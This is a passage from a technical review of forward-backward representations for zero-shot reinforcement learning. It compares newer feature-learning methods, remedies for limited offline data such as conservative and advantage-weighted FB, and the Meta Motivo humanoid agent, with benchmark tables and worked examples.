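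In *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, Ollivier (2025) derived the best features theoretically. Earlier guarantees assumed that the reward was linear in the features. He instead asked which d features give the highest average return on random tasks, most of whose rewards are not linear in the features. He considered three kinds of task: those with a random goal to reach, those with a random reward in every state, and those with a random number of rewards of random size and sign in scattered states. The same features were best for all three.

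To state the result, let P be the transition probabilities between state-action pairs under a reference policy, such as the one that collected the data, and let Δ = I − γP. The inverse Δ⁻¹ is then that policy's table of expected visits, counted from the current step onward. Write Δ* for the same operator with time reversed. In a deterministic environment with γ close to 1:

- the best features are the strongest patterns of Δ⁻¹ + (Δ⁻¹)*
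- Laplacian features are the weakest patterns of Δ + Δ*
- FB's B comes from an approximation of Δ⁻¹ with d components

If the dynamics were the same forwards and backwards, Δ would equal Δ* and the three would coincide. In general they differ, but Ollivier suggests that FB and the Laplacian did well in the benchmark because, of the methods tested, they came closest to the best features. His result also supports FB's bias towards smooth rewards. The best features capture long-range structure when γ is close to 1 and fine detail when γ is close to 0.

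The proof assumes a large penalty for departing from the reference policy, so it amounts to a single small step of policy improvement. Ollivier says it is unclear how far the result extends in practice, and he gives no algorithm for learning the best features.

Another theorem in the paper shows that the Bellman error of successor features, averaged over future tasks, depends only on the number of independent features. A small error therefore does not identify good features. The losses used to train the features are not a reliable guide either, since Touati and colleagues report that in the benchmark they always fell smoothly, even for methods that could not reach a single goal. The difficulty common to all the methods was learning ψ or F and the policies. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) avoids some of this difficulty by computing successor features directly from the Laplacian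 features instead of training a network to predict them for a family of policies.

### Predicting embeddings instead of visits

FB learns B and F together from a target that changes as the policies change. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, asked whether this is necessary. Their method, RLDP, first trains only the features. It encodes a state, uses a small learned model to predict how the embedding changes over the next five recorded actions, and trains the networks to match these predictions to the embeddings of the recorded states that followed. This step uses no policy, reward or discount factor, and never evaluates an action that is missing from the data. RLDP then freezes the features, uses them as B, and trains F and the policies with the usual FB loss.

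A network trained only on prediction can predict perfectly by giving every state the same embedding. Jajoo and colleagues took a common precaution, using a slowly updated copy of the encoder as the target, but found it insufficient. The embeddings did not collapse completely, but those of randomly chosen states became more alike during training, which shrinks the set of rewards they can express. Adding the orthonormality loss stopped this, even with a weight of 0.01.

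The comparison covered four sources of features with d = 512 on the RND data, with four random seeds. One of them, proto successor measures (PSM), learns features from the successor measures of an explicitly defined class of policies, whereas in FB the task vectors define the policies. The table averages the published scores for the four tasks in each environment.

| Environment | Random features | FB | PSM | RLDP |
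|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 198 | 764 | 712 | 624 |
| Cheetah | 128 | 377 | 434 | 436 |
| Quadruped | 171 | 554 | 546 | 613 |
| Point in a maze | 183 | 610 | 629 | 671 |
| All 16 tasks | 170 | 576 | 580 | 586 |

The three trained methods are practically tied. Their averages differ by at most 10 points, and the standard deviation between seeds was above 25 for most individual tasks. FB's lead on the walker comes mostly from the flipping task, where it scored 977 against 621 for PSM and 493 for RLDP. The results support the claim that RLDP can match more complicated methods in these environments, but not that it is better on average. Jajoo and colleagues also found RLDP competitive across 45 tasks with a simulated humanoid, and they report a clearer advantage on datasets with little coverage.

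Random features scored 685 on the quadruped in the earlier benchmark and 171 here, although both used data from the same exploration algorithm. The two studies used different values of d and training set-ups, so their scores cannot be compared.

Jajoo and colleagues also prove that the policy's loss shrinks towards zero as the RLDP loss and the policy network's error do. The proof assumes that the reward is linear in the features and that the data cover what the best policy would do. A small training loss therefore doesn't show whether the features can express the reward a user has in mind, the same gap seen with the coordinates.

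Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, also train by predicting embeddings, but over the whole discounted future and for every policy π_z. TD-JEPA has a state encoder φ, a task encoder ψ and a predictor T. For a transition from s to s₁, training pushes the prediction towards

T(φ(s), a, z) ≈ ψ(s₁) + γ T(φ(s₁), a₁, z)

where a₁ is the action that π_z takes in s₁. This is the Bellman equation for successor features with ψ as the cumulants, so T does the work of F, and ψ does the work of B. A second predictor does the same with the two encoders swapped, and that is how ψ itself learns. Both encoders have an orthonormality loss.

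With two encoders, the state and the task can be described differently. In an example from Bagatella and colleagues, a robot in a building needs the positions and velocities of its joints to control them, while its tasks may depend only on the building's layout. In principle, this separation makes task vectors easier to interpret, for the same reason as restricting B's input in Ms. Pacman. But the loss does not force ψ to leave out the joints, and Bagatella and colleagues did not examine what ψ contained.

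The TD-JEPA paper proves that an idealised TD-JEPA improves an approximation of the successor measures, the same object that FB factorises. The main form of the proof assumes that a transition between two states is equally likely in either direction. The paper leaves objectives that work for asymmetric dynamics to future work.

### FB against newer rivals

Bagatella and colleagues ran the broadest comparison so far, with 65 tasks on 13 datasets. Four datasets came from ExORL and tested rewards. The other nine came from OGBench and tested goal-reaching with a four-legged robot in mazes and with a robot arm. They trained each agent once on the physical state and once on camera images. They gave every method the same architecture and tuned each over a similar range of settings.

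HILP, one of the rival methods, has embeddings whose meaning is partly known. Di Ventura and colleagues explain that it places states so that the distance between two embeddings matches the number of steps between the states. Its reward for a vector z is (φ(s₁) − φ(s))ᵀz, so the agent earns reward by moving in the direction z. For a new task, HILP uses least squares to find the direction whose rewards best match the task's. Distances are therefore measured in steps, but the individual axes remain arbitrary.

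Like TD-JEPA, BYOL-γ predicts future embeddings, but for the policy that collected the data. ICVF learns a factorisation of the successor measure. Bagatella and colleagues adapted both to the zero-shot setting for this comparison. ExORL scores are out of 1,000, and OGBench scores are success rates in percent.

| Method | ExORL, physical state | ExORL, images | OGBench, physical state | OGBench, images |
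|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 591 | 293 | 14.8 | 30.6 |
| ICVF | 619 | 439 | 30.9 | 25.2 |
| HILP | 620 | 391 | 38.0 | 32.6 |
| RLDP | 610 | 526 | 27.1 | 39.1 |
| BYOL-γ | 645 | 582 | 30.4 | 41.6 |
| FB | 648 | 456 | 39.0 | 39.9 |
| TD-JEPA | 661 | 629 | 38.0 | 41.3 |

Four years after its introduction, FB still matches the best methods when the agent receives the physical state. It falls behind on the ExORL tasks with images, where TD-JEPA scored 38% higher. Methods that predict embeddings generally did better with images.

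In the TD-JEPA study, the Laplacian is no longer a close second to FB. With the physical state as input, it reached 91% of FB's score on the ExORL tasks but only 38% of FB's success rate on the OGBench tasks. RLDP did about as well as FB in the comparison by Jajoo and colleagues, but in the TD-JEPA study it did worse than FB with the physical state and better with images on ExORL. Each of these papers promotes its own method, but FB was probably compared fairly in the TD-JEPA study because Touati co-wrote it.

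Results differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With the physical state, FB succeeded 52% of the time in a maze with exploratory data, compared with 20% for TD-JEPA and 2% for HILP. With the robot arm, HILP did better than FB. It moved two cubes to their places 20% of the time, compared with 3% for FB, and in tasks that involve a scene of several objects it succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 13% for FB. HILP had also beaten FB on cubes in the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, so the result does not depend on one team's tuning. Their explanation, that HILP explicitly learns how far each state is from a goal, would fit both results.

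Tuning affects scores substantially. Under the common protocol, HILP scored 1.3 times and RLDP 2.4 times what earlier publications reported for the same image-based tasks. These gains are larger than most of the gaps between methods in the table, so a small published lead over FB is weak evidence that a method is better unless FB was tuned as carefully.

The two studies support different claims about when simpler features are enough. Jajoo and colleagues argue that a few steps of prediction plus the orthonormality loss can learn features without successor measures. Bagatella and colleagues compared prediction over one step, over many steps of the data policy, and over many steps of the policies π_z. Modelling the data policy was often sufficient when the data came from competent behaviour, as in OGBench, but modelling the policies π_z was better on average. The gains of one-step FB, which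 also models only the data policy, are consistent with the finding that this is often sufficient. A single encoder for states and tasks also did fairly well, though separate encoders performed better more often.

### Designed cumulants and a learned B on the same tasks

None of these studies includes hand-designed cumulants. As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to compare them with a learned B on the same tasks and data.

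The nearest work on cumulants with known meanings, *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks* (Grimm, Higgins and colleagues, 2019), predates FB. It starts from disentangled features, which correspond to aspects of the world that can change independently, such as an object's horizontal position, vertical position and colour. It divides the range of each of k such features into m bins and defines one cumulant per bin, equal to 1 when the feature is in that bin and 0 otherwise. The agent learns a policy for each of the km cumulants, along with every policy's successor features under all of them. Given a new reward, it fits a weighted sum of the cumulants to that reward and, in each state, takes the action with the highest value under any of the learned policies.

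Grimm and colleagues prove that recombining the km policies is enough to solve at least (m + 1)ᵏ goal tasks, where the extra 1 accounts for tasks that ignore a feature. With k = 3 features and m = 10 bins each, 30 policies cover 1,331 tasks. The proof assumes that the agent can control each feature without disturbing the others and that the order of actions does not matter, which holds for tidying toys into a box but not for cooking a meal.

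Binning removes the problem with raw coordinates. With one cumulant for "x is in bin 3" and another for "y is in bin 7", the sum of the two is 2 in the chosen cell, 1 elsewhere in its row and column, and 0 in the rest of the room. A 10 × 10 room needs 20 cumulants instead of one for each of its 100 cells, and each weight has a plain meaning. But weighted sums of these cumulants still can't express every reward. If a user wants the agent to go to either (3, 7) or (5, 2), adding the four cumulants gives a reward of 2 in both cells, but also in (3, 2) and (5, 7). The ring with two components failed in a similar way, but with binned cumulants a person can spot the mistake by reading the weights.

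Grimm and colleagues also learn their features rather than designing them by hand, using an existing algorithm for finding disentangled features in the agent's observations. Someone still has to check what each feature responds to before naming it, but a feature that tracks only one aspect of the world is much easier to name than a component of B, which may mix several.

The indirect evidence on designed cumulants is mixed. The maze results show that natural descriptions of a state can be useless as cumulants, even when they are complete. But the benchmark rewards suggest that a designer who knows the tasks could choose useful ones. All four cheetah tasks reward forward or backward speed up to some limit, so forward speed alone would nearly cover them. A weight of +1 rewards the robot for running forwards as fast as possible, which also earns the full reward for walking, and a weight of −1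 does the same for the backward tasks. FB, with 50 learned components, averaged 513 out of 1,000 on these tasks with the RND data. A designed cumulant would not necessarily score higher, because the data and the training of ψ and the policy would limit it too, but its task vector would be a single number that is easy to interpret.

A comparison on those terms would be unfair to B, because the designer would have seen the test. In a fair comparison, the designer would choose the cumulants, perhaps joint angles, speeds, heights and their squares, before learning what the tasks are. This experiment could use the set-up of Touati and colleagues with little change, since the set-up accepts any features in place of the ten learned kinds. Besides the return on each task, the experiment would need to measure how well a person who sees only z can predict what the agent will do. None of the benchmarks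 has measured this for any kind of feature.

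## Experiments on limited offline data

Most of the benchmarks so far trained FB on data from exploration algorithms. Datasets from real machines are usually smaller and less varied, because the people or controllers running the machines were doing a job and had no reason to try unusual actions. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the quality of the embeddings depends on their dimension d and on the coverage of the data distribution ρ.

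Poor data coverage can cause two different failures. In an encoding failure, the task vector decodes to a reward that the user did not ask for. In a policy failure, it decodes to the right reward, but the policy it selects does not earn that reward. Comparing the decoded reward B(s)ᵀC⁻¹z with the requested reward over stored states distinguishes the two before the agent runs. The vector still represents the requested goal after a policy failure, but after an encoding failure the agent may competently pursue the wrong goal.

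### How unseen actions inflate the values

The FB loss uses the action that π_z would take in the next state, but the dataset may not include that action in that state. The network still outputs a value for the action, and nothing in the data can correct that value.

In the three-state cycle with γ = 0.5 and a reward of 1 for reaching state 2, the values are 0.571 from state 0, 1.143 from state 1 and 0.286 from state 2. Suppose state 0 also has an action that leaves the agent where it is, that this action never appears in the data, and that the untrained part of the network happens to give it a value of 2.

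1. The policy for this reward compares 2 with 0.571 and presses the button in state 0.
2. For the recorded move from state 2 to state 0, the training target is now 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, instead of 0.286.
3. For the move from state 1 to state 2 it becomes 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and for the move from state 0 to state 1 it becomes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. Every value in the cycle is now too high.
4. The data contain no press of the button, so the 2 stays.

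When the agent runs, it presses the button forever and earns nothing. An agent that collected its own data would discover this, and the estimate would fall.

An untrained output can just as easily be too low, but the policy selects actions with high values, so the errors that matter are mostly overestimates. An ordinary agent has this problem for one reward, whereas FB has it for every z, because each z has its own policy that maximizes F(s, a, z)ᵀz.

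The failure is mainly in the policy, since decoding does not use F. But B trains on the same targets as F, so inflated values can also change which functions of the state B learns, and therefore how rewards are decoded.

### When the reward comes from other states

Encoding can fail even if F is perfect, because Touati and Ollivier's correction for reward samples that do not come from ρ is exact only when B can express the reward. Otherwise, the decoded reward depends on which states the samples came from.

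Suppose B has two components in the cycle, one equal to 1 only in state 0 and the other equal to 1 only in states 1 and 2. The user wants a reward of 0.5 in state 0, 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. B cannot separate states 1 and 2, so regression gives them both the average of their rewards, weighted by how common each is among the samples. The same request can therefore decode to different rewards depending on the data. If state 1 is nine times as common as state 2, both decode to 0.1, and state 0 has the highest decoded reward. If state 2 is nine times as common, both decode to 0.9, and the agent heads for states 1 and 2.

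The extreme case is a reward that is nonzero only near a goal g. If no sample lies near g, every sampled reward is 0, so the task vector is also 0 and contains no information about the goal. Using B(g) as the task vector avoids the zero vector, but if the data contain nothing like g, B(g) is an extrapolation.

### Conservative FB

*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2023) examined how zero-shot methods degrade on small or narrow datasets. On the maze tasks, predicted Q-values rose as the dataset became smaller or less diverse, while actual returns fell.

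Jeen and colleagues also built a test that isolates the effect of missing actions. They deleted every transition with a leftward push from exploratory maze data, then asked the agent to reach two goals. The remaining data were sufficient for both. FB overestimated the value of the missing actions and reached neither goal, even in its best run after a million updates. An FB agent trained with a penalty on unseen actions reached both. FB's failure was probably in its policy, because the remaining data still covered the states that define the goals, but Jeen and colleagues did not decode the task vectors to check.

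The penalty adapts conservative Q-learning (CQL), a standard method for training an agent offline on one reward. CQL lowers the values of the actions that the network currently rates highest and raises those of the recorded actions. The value-conservative version, VC-FB, does the same for randomly drawn task vectors:

L_VC = α( E[F(s, a′, z)ᵀz] − E[F(s, a, z)ᵀz] − H(μ) ) + L

Here L is the FB loss, a is the recorded action, and a′ comes from μ, a distribution that gives more probability to actions with high predicted values. The entropy H(μ) keeps μ from collapsing onto a single action. The weight α grows when the gap between the two averages exceeds a set budget and shrinks towards 0 otherwise. Jeen and colleagues took this rule from the original CQL paper after finding that fixed weights did not work reliably across environments.

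The measure-conservative version, MC-FB, replaces the final z in each product with B(s′), for states s′ drawn from the data. It lowers the predicted visits to every state after an unseen action, because an action with unknown effects should not count as a way to reach any state.

Lowering the predicted visits for unseen actions is cautious only if rewards are not negative, which Jeen and colleagues assume. If the task is to avoid state x, for example, predicting fewer visits to x makes an unseen action look safer.

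Both penalties also change how F can be interpreted. MC-FB can push the average predicted density for unseen actions below the correct 1/(1 − γ). A low value on a map of predicted visits may then mean either that the policy does not go there or only that the data do not show what the action does. The VC-FB penalty acts on F, so it disturbs the decoded reward only indirectly.

### Scores on small and narrow datasets

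Jeen and colleagues made their small datasets by drawing 100,000 transitions at random from three ExORL collections. RND, which seeks states that are hard to predict, collected the most diverse data, followed by DIAYN, which learns a set of distinguishable skills, and then an agent acting at random. The 17 tasks covered the walker, the quadruped, a maze and the Jaco arm, with five random seeds. The single-task baseline, CQL, trained on each task's rewards.

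Across the three small datasets, the interquartile mean score (the average of the middle half of the results) was 99 for FB, 136 for MC-FB and 148 for VC-FB, compared with 128 for CQL and 92 for successor features on Laplacian features. The RND data show more clearly where the gains came from. The table averages the published task scores, which have a maximum of 1,000.

| Environment | FB, full data | FB, 100,000 | VC-FB, 100,000 | MC-FB, 100,000 | CQL, 100,000 |
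|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 639 | 252 | 394 | 249 | 187 |
| Quadruped | 656 | 97 | 156 | 97 | 128 |
| Maze | 220 | 96 | 285 | 302 | 312 |
| Jaco arm | 40 | 2 | 3 | 13 | 29 |

With the smaller dataset, FB lost more than half its score in every environment. VC-FB recovered part of the loss on the walker and the quadruped, while MC-FB helped only in the maze and, slightly, with the arm. No method learned much from the random data.

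The lead over CQL is weaker evidence than it looks. The CQL baseline used a fixed penalty weight, which Jeen and colleagues had rejected for their own methods. Offline TD3, the other single-task baseline, did worse than CQL overall but averaged 487 on the quadruped with the small DIAYN dataset, where FB averaged 323 and VC-FB 299. All the scores also come from the training step with the highest average over the test tasks. Someone who does not yet know the tasks cannot choose that step, and choosing it hides any later collapse in performance.

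Jeen and colleagues also report that FB reached 80% of offline TD3's performance on the small datasets, close to the 85% that Touati and colleagues found on full RND data. Limited data therefore hurt TD3 about as much as FB, so part of FB's drop in performance is due to what the data contain, not how FB uses them.

On the full datasets, FB scored 256, VC-FB 267 and MC-FB 271, and Jeen and colleagues conclude that the penalties do no harm. That holds for the aggregate scores, but on the quadruped with the full DIAYN data, VC-FB averaged 266 against 544 for FB. The penalties also tripled the training time for each environment, from about 4 hours to 12.

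A third variant applied the penalty only to task vectors of the form B(s) for recorded states, on the reasoning that users are more likely to ask for such goals. It scored 108, while VC-FB, which drew half its vectors from such states and half from random directions, scored 148. Penalising values only for goals in the data evidently leaves values for other tasks inflated.

The second type of dataset, from the D4RL benchmark, was narrow rather than small because its data came from agents at different stages of learning a single task. Across six datasets with two robots, FB scored 5, MC-FB 28, VC-FB 34 and CQL 48.

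Jeen and colleagues measured returns and predicted Q-values throughout. A low return with a high predicted Q-value shows that the prediction is wrong, which points to a policy failure but does not rule out an encoding failure in the same run. In the maze with random data, every FB variant scored 0 in the three rooms where the agent did not start. The agent may have had a correct vector but been unable to follow it, or the vector may have been meaningless because the data barely covered those rooms.

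### Weighting recorded actions

Another remedy restricts the policy rather than changing the values. Cetin and colleagues used advantage weighting, which trains the policy to reproduce the recorded actions, with more weight on those that are good for z, instead of training it to maximise F(s, a, z)ᵀz. The weight is proportional to exp(A/β), where A is the predicted value of the recorded action minus the average predicted value of the policy's own actions. The constant β sets how much the weights differ.

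Because the policy imitates recorded actions, the next action in the FB loss is usually one that the data support. When the agent runs, it samples several actions from the policy and takes the one with the highest predicted value, so it can still choose among supported actions.

Cetin and colleagues also changed the training target from the smaller of two predictions to their average. Using the smaller predicted number of visits is cautious only for some rewards, because it gives a low value for a reward r and a high value for −r. The same objection applies to MC-FB.

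The D4RL scores allow a rough comparison with conservative FB because the studies share six datasets. Scores are normalised so that a random agent gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Cetin and colleagues call their advantage-weighted version FB-AW.

| Dataset | FB, Jeen and colleagues | VC-FB | FB, Cetin and colleagues | FB-AW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 3 | 39 | 49 | 60 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 7 | 31 | 31 | 53 |
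| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 3 | 27 | 92 | 100 |
| Walker2d, medium | 7 | 42 | 0.5 | 81 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 12 | 20 | 10 | 92 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 3 | 82 | 0.3 | 110 |

FB-AW scored higher than VC-FB on all six. The two columns for plain FB differ so much on HalfCheetah that part of VC-FB's gain there may have come from a badly tuned baseline. Cetin and colleagues tuned their settings for each environment, which also favours their results. But plain FB failed on Walker2d in both studies, so tuning alone does not solve the problem.

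Across all nine D4RL locomotion datasets, plain FB averaged 22 and FB-AW averaged 77. The single-task methods IQL and XQL, which trained on the rewards, averaged 77 and 84. On two robot-arm kitchen datasets, plain FB scored 4 and 5, while FB-AW scored 47 and 48.5, about the same as IQL.

The weighting does not help with every dataset. Cetin and colleagues also trained on mixed data, which pool the recordings of single-task agents as they learned a few standard tasks. On the simulated humanoid, plain FB scored near zero with these data, and only mixed data with weighting gave reasonable results. With purely exploratory RND data, weighting lowered the scores on the locomotion robots, though it more than doubled the best score with the Jaco arm. Exploratory data contain few good actions to copy, so a policy that stays close to them may be too conservative. Cetin and colleagues recommend training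 several variants and comparing them on a few validation tasks, which gives up some of the independence from known tasks that zero-shot methods are meant to have.

Advantage weighting also requires accurate advantages. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that biased values can reduce the policy to plain imitation. Suppose two actions appear equally often in the data for some state, and one has an advantage 0.1 higher for z. The policy chooses that action 73% of the time with β = 0.1, but only 52% of the time with β = 1. If the weights are nearly equal for every z, all the task vectors select nearly the same behaviour. Each vector still decodes to its own reward, but the agent acts on none of them, and someone reading z could not detect this policy failure. The paper proposes attention-based networks for F and B that can represent the values more accurately.

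Advantage weighting, like CQL, was already a standard offline technique for single rewards. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still presents the value-conservative algorithm in its original form, but as of October 2026 that algorithm is one of several remedies. One-step FB keeps unseen actions out of its representation loss. RLDP, which has a reported advantage at low coverage, keeps them out of feature learning. This protects RLDP's B, and therefore the decoded reward, but its F can still overestimate.

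### Features that depend on the task

Cetin and colleagues' other change, auto-regressive features, addresses encoding. Ordinary FB describes every reward by its correlation with the same d features, which blurs it. They divided z and B into blocks and computed them in order. The first block works as usual:

z₁ = E[r(s)B₁(s)]

The features in the second block depend on the result:

z₂ = E[r(s)B₂(s, z₁)]

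A third block can depend on the first two, and so on. The experiments use four or eight blocks. If z₁ shows that the reward is in the top-left corner, B₂ can use its components to represent details of that corner. Cetin and colleagues prove that two blocks are enough to approximate any continuous rule for turning rewards into vectors, provided the environment has finitely many states and the rule maps a zero reward to a zero vector.

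On the ring of eight states, the sine and cosine features alone merged rewards at states 1 and 3 into a goal at state 2. A third feature can separate them if it depends on z₁, the sine and cosine components of z. When z₁ points at state 2, the third feature is 1 at states 1 and 3, −1.41 at state 2 and 0 elsewhere. For the rewards at states 1 and 3, its component z₂ is 2/8 = 0.25, and the decoded reward becomes 0.75 at both states and −0.35 between them, so the agent now has the right goals.

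The same component also separates tasks that used to share a direction. z₂ is −0.18 for "reach state 2" and 0 for "avoid state 6", so the whole vector now identifies the task better.

However, individual components become harder to interpret. When z₁ points at state 6, the third feature can describe states 5, 6 and 7 instead, so a value of 0.25 refers to different places in different tasks. Assigning one fixed meaning to each component of z can then be right for the first block at most. The encoding is also no longer linear, so the vector for two goals is not the sum of their vectors. The user has to recompute it from the combined reward, block by block.

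Auto-regressive FB also loses a way to interpret the embeddings. In ordinary FB, F(s, a, z)ᵀz_r predicts how well the policy for one task would do on any other. With task-dependent features, the formula holds only when z equals z_r, so F can no longer be used to compare a policy's performance across tasks.

On D4RL, adding eight blocks to FB-AW raised the average from 77 to 80, which is within the margin of error. The new features brought a 15% gain with the Jaco arm and helped slightly in locomotion tasks that had not contributed to the mixed data, except with the humanoid. These results fit the idea that finer encoding helps when a task needs it. But Cetin and colleagues report returns, not how closely the decoded rewards matched the requested ones, so the experiments measure encoding only through its effect on behaviour.

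### Collecting better data

Limited data can also come from the agent itself. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Dual-Value Forward-Backward Representation*, studied FB agents that collect their own data without rewards. After a million steps, they drew 20 random task vectors for the walker and ran each policy four times. The walker covered only short distances. An agent driven by RND travelled much further, and FB trained offline on that agent's data also learned to walk long distances.

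They then checked whether predicted values ranked trajectories in the same order as their actual walking rewards. The FB agent trained on its own data predicted higher values for poor trajectories than for good ones, while FB trained on RND data predicted higher values for the good ones. This test examines F(s, a, z)ᵀz, which is closer to the source of the failure than a return is. It still combines F with the estimated task vector, so a bad ranking could come from either.

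Paying the agent to explore seems an obvious fix, but it conflicts with what F learns. F(s, a, z)ᵀz is already the Q-function of one particular reward, the decoded reward of z. An exploration bonus in the same Q-function would make F and z disagree about the task. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a second Q-function for exploration and left the FB loss unchanged. The policy maximises

F(s, a, z)ᵀz + αQ_P(s, a, z)

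where Q_P is the exploration value and α is 5. Its reward has two parts. One is the RND bonus for unfamiliar states. The other, the contrastive entropy reward, comes from two small networks that learn to match each transition with the backward embedding of the state it reached. The agent earns more for a transition that resembles even its nearest task vectors only weakly, which encourages behaviours that are easy to tell apart.

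Sun and colleagues gave each method 2 million steps without rewards, then 10,000 steps in the task to estimate z, and repeated this with six seeds. Averaging the published scores for the four tasks of each robot gives:

| Robot | FB collecting its own data | Dual-value FB |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 114 | 686 |
| Quadruped | 629 | 715 |
| Hopper (one-legged) | 3 | 101 |

Exploration made the largest difference on the walker and little difference on the quadruped, where plain FB already did well. Scores on the hopper remained poor relative to the maximum of 1,000. Sun and colleagues report that a version without the contrastive reward also generalised zero-shot to all the tasks, whereas plain FB failed on most of them. The second Q-function with an ordinary exploration bonus therefore seems to account for much of the gain.

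Dual-value FB works by collecting more data, so it cannot make up for gaps in a fixed dataset. Its policy is also not strictly the policy for its task vector z. The reward decoded from z is still exact for F, but the policy is trained to maximise that reward plus an exploration bonus. An observer who decodes z correctly would therefore recover only part of the agent's objective.

Sun and colleagues estimate z from 10,000 steps collected by running random policies in the task, but F and B were trained on stored data, which is the mismatch described above. They average reward times B over these steps and report no correction, so their scores include any encoding error the mismatch causes.

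Sun and colleagues also use the decoded reward when they improve the zero-shot policy with real rewards. They train a new Q-function and rescale the task's rewards so that their average matches that of the decoded reward. With this rescaling, 100,000 further steps raised the walker's average from 686 to 852. Without it, the pre-trained values outweighed the new ones and learning was slow. Jeen and colleagues had tried fine-tuning their conservative models in the environment and found no improvement. They kept updating F and B on the narrow data that one task produces, whereas Sun and colleagues updated only the policy and the new Q-function.

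### Choosing which task vectors to train and run

FB trains on only a sample of task vectors, and with limited data many random vectors represent rewards that no recorded behaviour comes close to achieving. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* addresses this by sampling tasks from the recorded behaviour. Its definition of the successor measure counts the current state as the first visit, but its training loss, like the one in this report, starts counting from the next state.

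Concentrating training on fewer task vectors makes F more accurate near those vectors and less reliable elsewhere. The conservative variant that used only B(s) for its penalty did worse than the one with random vectors, so narrowing the set of vectors can hurt performance. The decoding formula works for any z, regardless of how the training vectors were sampled, so a vector far from them may be readable and still select a poor policy.

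*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) keeps a trained FB model and changes the vector instead. It starts from the z that the usual formula gives and searches for a better one. It relies on an estimate of how much more often the policy visits a state than the data do:

w_z(s) ≈ (1 − γ) μ(z)ᵀB(s)

Here μ(z) is the average of F(s₀, a₀, z) over the states and actions where episodes begin. In the plain cycle, when all states are equally common and episodes start in state 0, the ratios are 0.43, 1.71 and 0.86. Multiplying the reward by these ratios and averaging over the data gives the policy's expected return, up to the factor 1 − γ, so a user can estimate how well a policy would do on a new reward without running the policy.

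The ratio can also be used to check F. If the policy stays among recorded states, its ratios must average exactly 1, as they do here, and none can be negative. An average of 3 would mean that F predicts three times as many visits as there are time steps, whatever the reward.

But the ratio depends on the same F that overestimates unseen actions. Choosing the z with the highest predicted return favours vectors whose returns F overestimates, just as choosing the action with the highest value favours overestimated actions.

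FB uses one vector both to represent a reward and to select a policy for it, but even a successful search splits these roles between two vectors. The starting vector decodes to the reward that the user requested, as far as B can express it. The improved vector decodes to a different reward, whose policy happens to earn more on the requested one. For example, an agent that stops short of its goal might do better with the vector of a point beyond it. Someone who found that vector without knowing how it was chosen would decode it correctly but wrongly conclude that the user wanted the further point.

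### Partial observation

All these remedies assume that the agent observes the full state. Cetin and colleagues list this assumption among the limits of their experiments, whose environments had no noise and did not require memory. Real sensors miss part of the state, and collecting more data of the same kind does not fix this.

Suppose states 0 and 1 of the cycle look identical to the agent. B must give them the same embedding, so a reward of 1 at state 0 decodes to 0.5 at both, which is an encoding failure. F fails in a different way. Because the agent cannot tell the states apart, F learns the average of their futures, and the policy has to choose one action for both. The interference that Bobrin and colleagues found in grid worlds with hidden layouts is this second type of failure.

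An agent with memory can do better, because if it was in state 2 one step ago, it must now be in state 0. If only F and the policy receive the history, the agent can find its way, but the reward stays inexact because B still cannot distinguish the two states. If B receives the history too, the reward can be exact. The task vector then represents a reward over sequences of observations, which, unlike the Ms. Pacman rewards, cannot be drawn as a map of places.

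## Meta Motivo: tests on a simulated humanoid

Meta Motivo controls a simulated human body. The body's state consists of 358 numbers, and it receives 69 joint commands at every step. An agent that moves the body at random falls over, so it collects almost no data on useful movement. Tirinzoni and colleagues used recordings of people moving to solve this problem. The recordings also influence how the agent behaves for each task vector.

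### Why plain FB fails on this body

The body has 24 rigid parts. The state lists their positions, rotations and velocities relative to the body's position and facing direction. Thirty times a second, the agent sets a target for each joint, and a controller moves the joints towards these targets.

Tirinzoni and colleagues trained plain FB on this body with the same settings as their own algorithm and let it collect its own data. Its average return on the reward tasks was 24 out of a possible 300. It reached none of the test poses and followed none of the recorded motions. The agent learned to get roughly upright but could not stay upright.

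They attribute the failure to exploration. A plain FB agent explores by adding random noise to each joint command, and independent noise on 69 commands is very unlikely to produce a step. B then learns only from the states of a body that keeps falling, so the task vectors mostly represent rewards over those states, and their policies collect more of the same data.

A fixed dataset would avoid this problem if it covered the useful movements. RND can collect such data for a two-legged walker, but Tirinzoni and colleagues say it could not for the humanoid. In a comparison by Jajoo and colleagues, plain FB averaged 11 on eight crawling tasks, while FB-CPR, the algorithm behind Meta Motivo, averaged 75.

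Training for diverse behaviour does not solve the problem either. Tirinzoni and colleagues tried METRA, which learns skills that lead to states far apart. The agent learned to fall and lie still in many positions, which satisfied its training objective. When they restricted METRA's features to the velocity of the pelvis, it learned to move in different directions. An agent with this many joints seems to need some indication of which differences between states matter. A designer can provide this indication by choosing the inputs, as in Ms. Pacman, and FB-CPR gets it from recordings.

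### How FB-CPR uses recordings

FB-CPR stands for "forward-backward representations with conditional policy regularization". It trains F and B with the usual FB losses but changes the loss for the policy:

L(π) = −E[F(s, a, z)ᵀz] + α KL(p_π, p_M)

Here p_π(s, z) is how often state s occurs together with task vector z when the agent draws a z and runs π_z. The distribution p_M(s, z) is the equivalent for the recordings, with each state paired with the task vector of the clip it comes from. The KL divergence measures how much p_π differs from p_M.

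The algorithm computes a clip's vector with the ER_FB formula, averaging B over eight consecutive states, and rescales it to length √d. It trains B and the policies at the same time.

Neither distribution is known, but the KL term can be rewritten as a reward. Up to a constant factor, reducing it means increasing the expected discounted sum of log(p_M/p_π) along the policy's path. To estimate this ratio, FB-CPR trains a discriminator, a network D(s, z) that outputs a number between 0 and 1:

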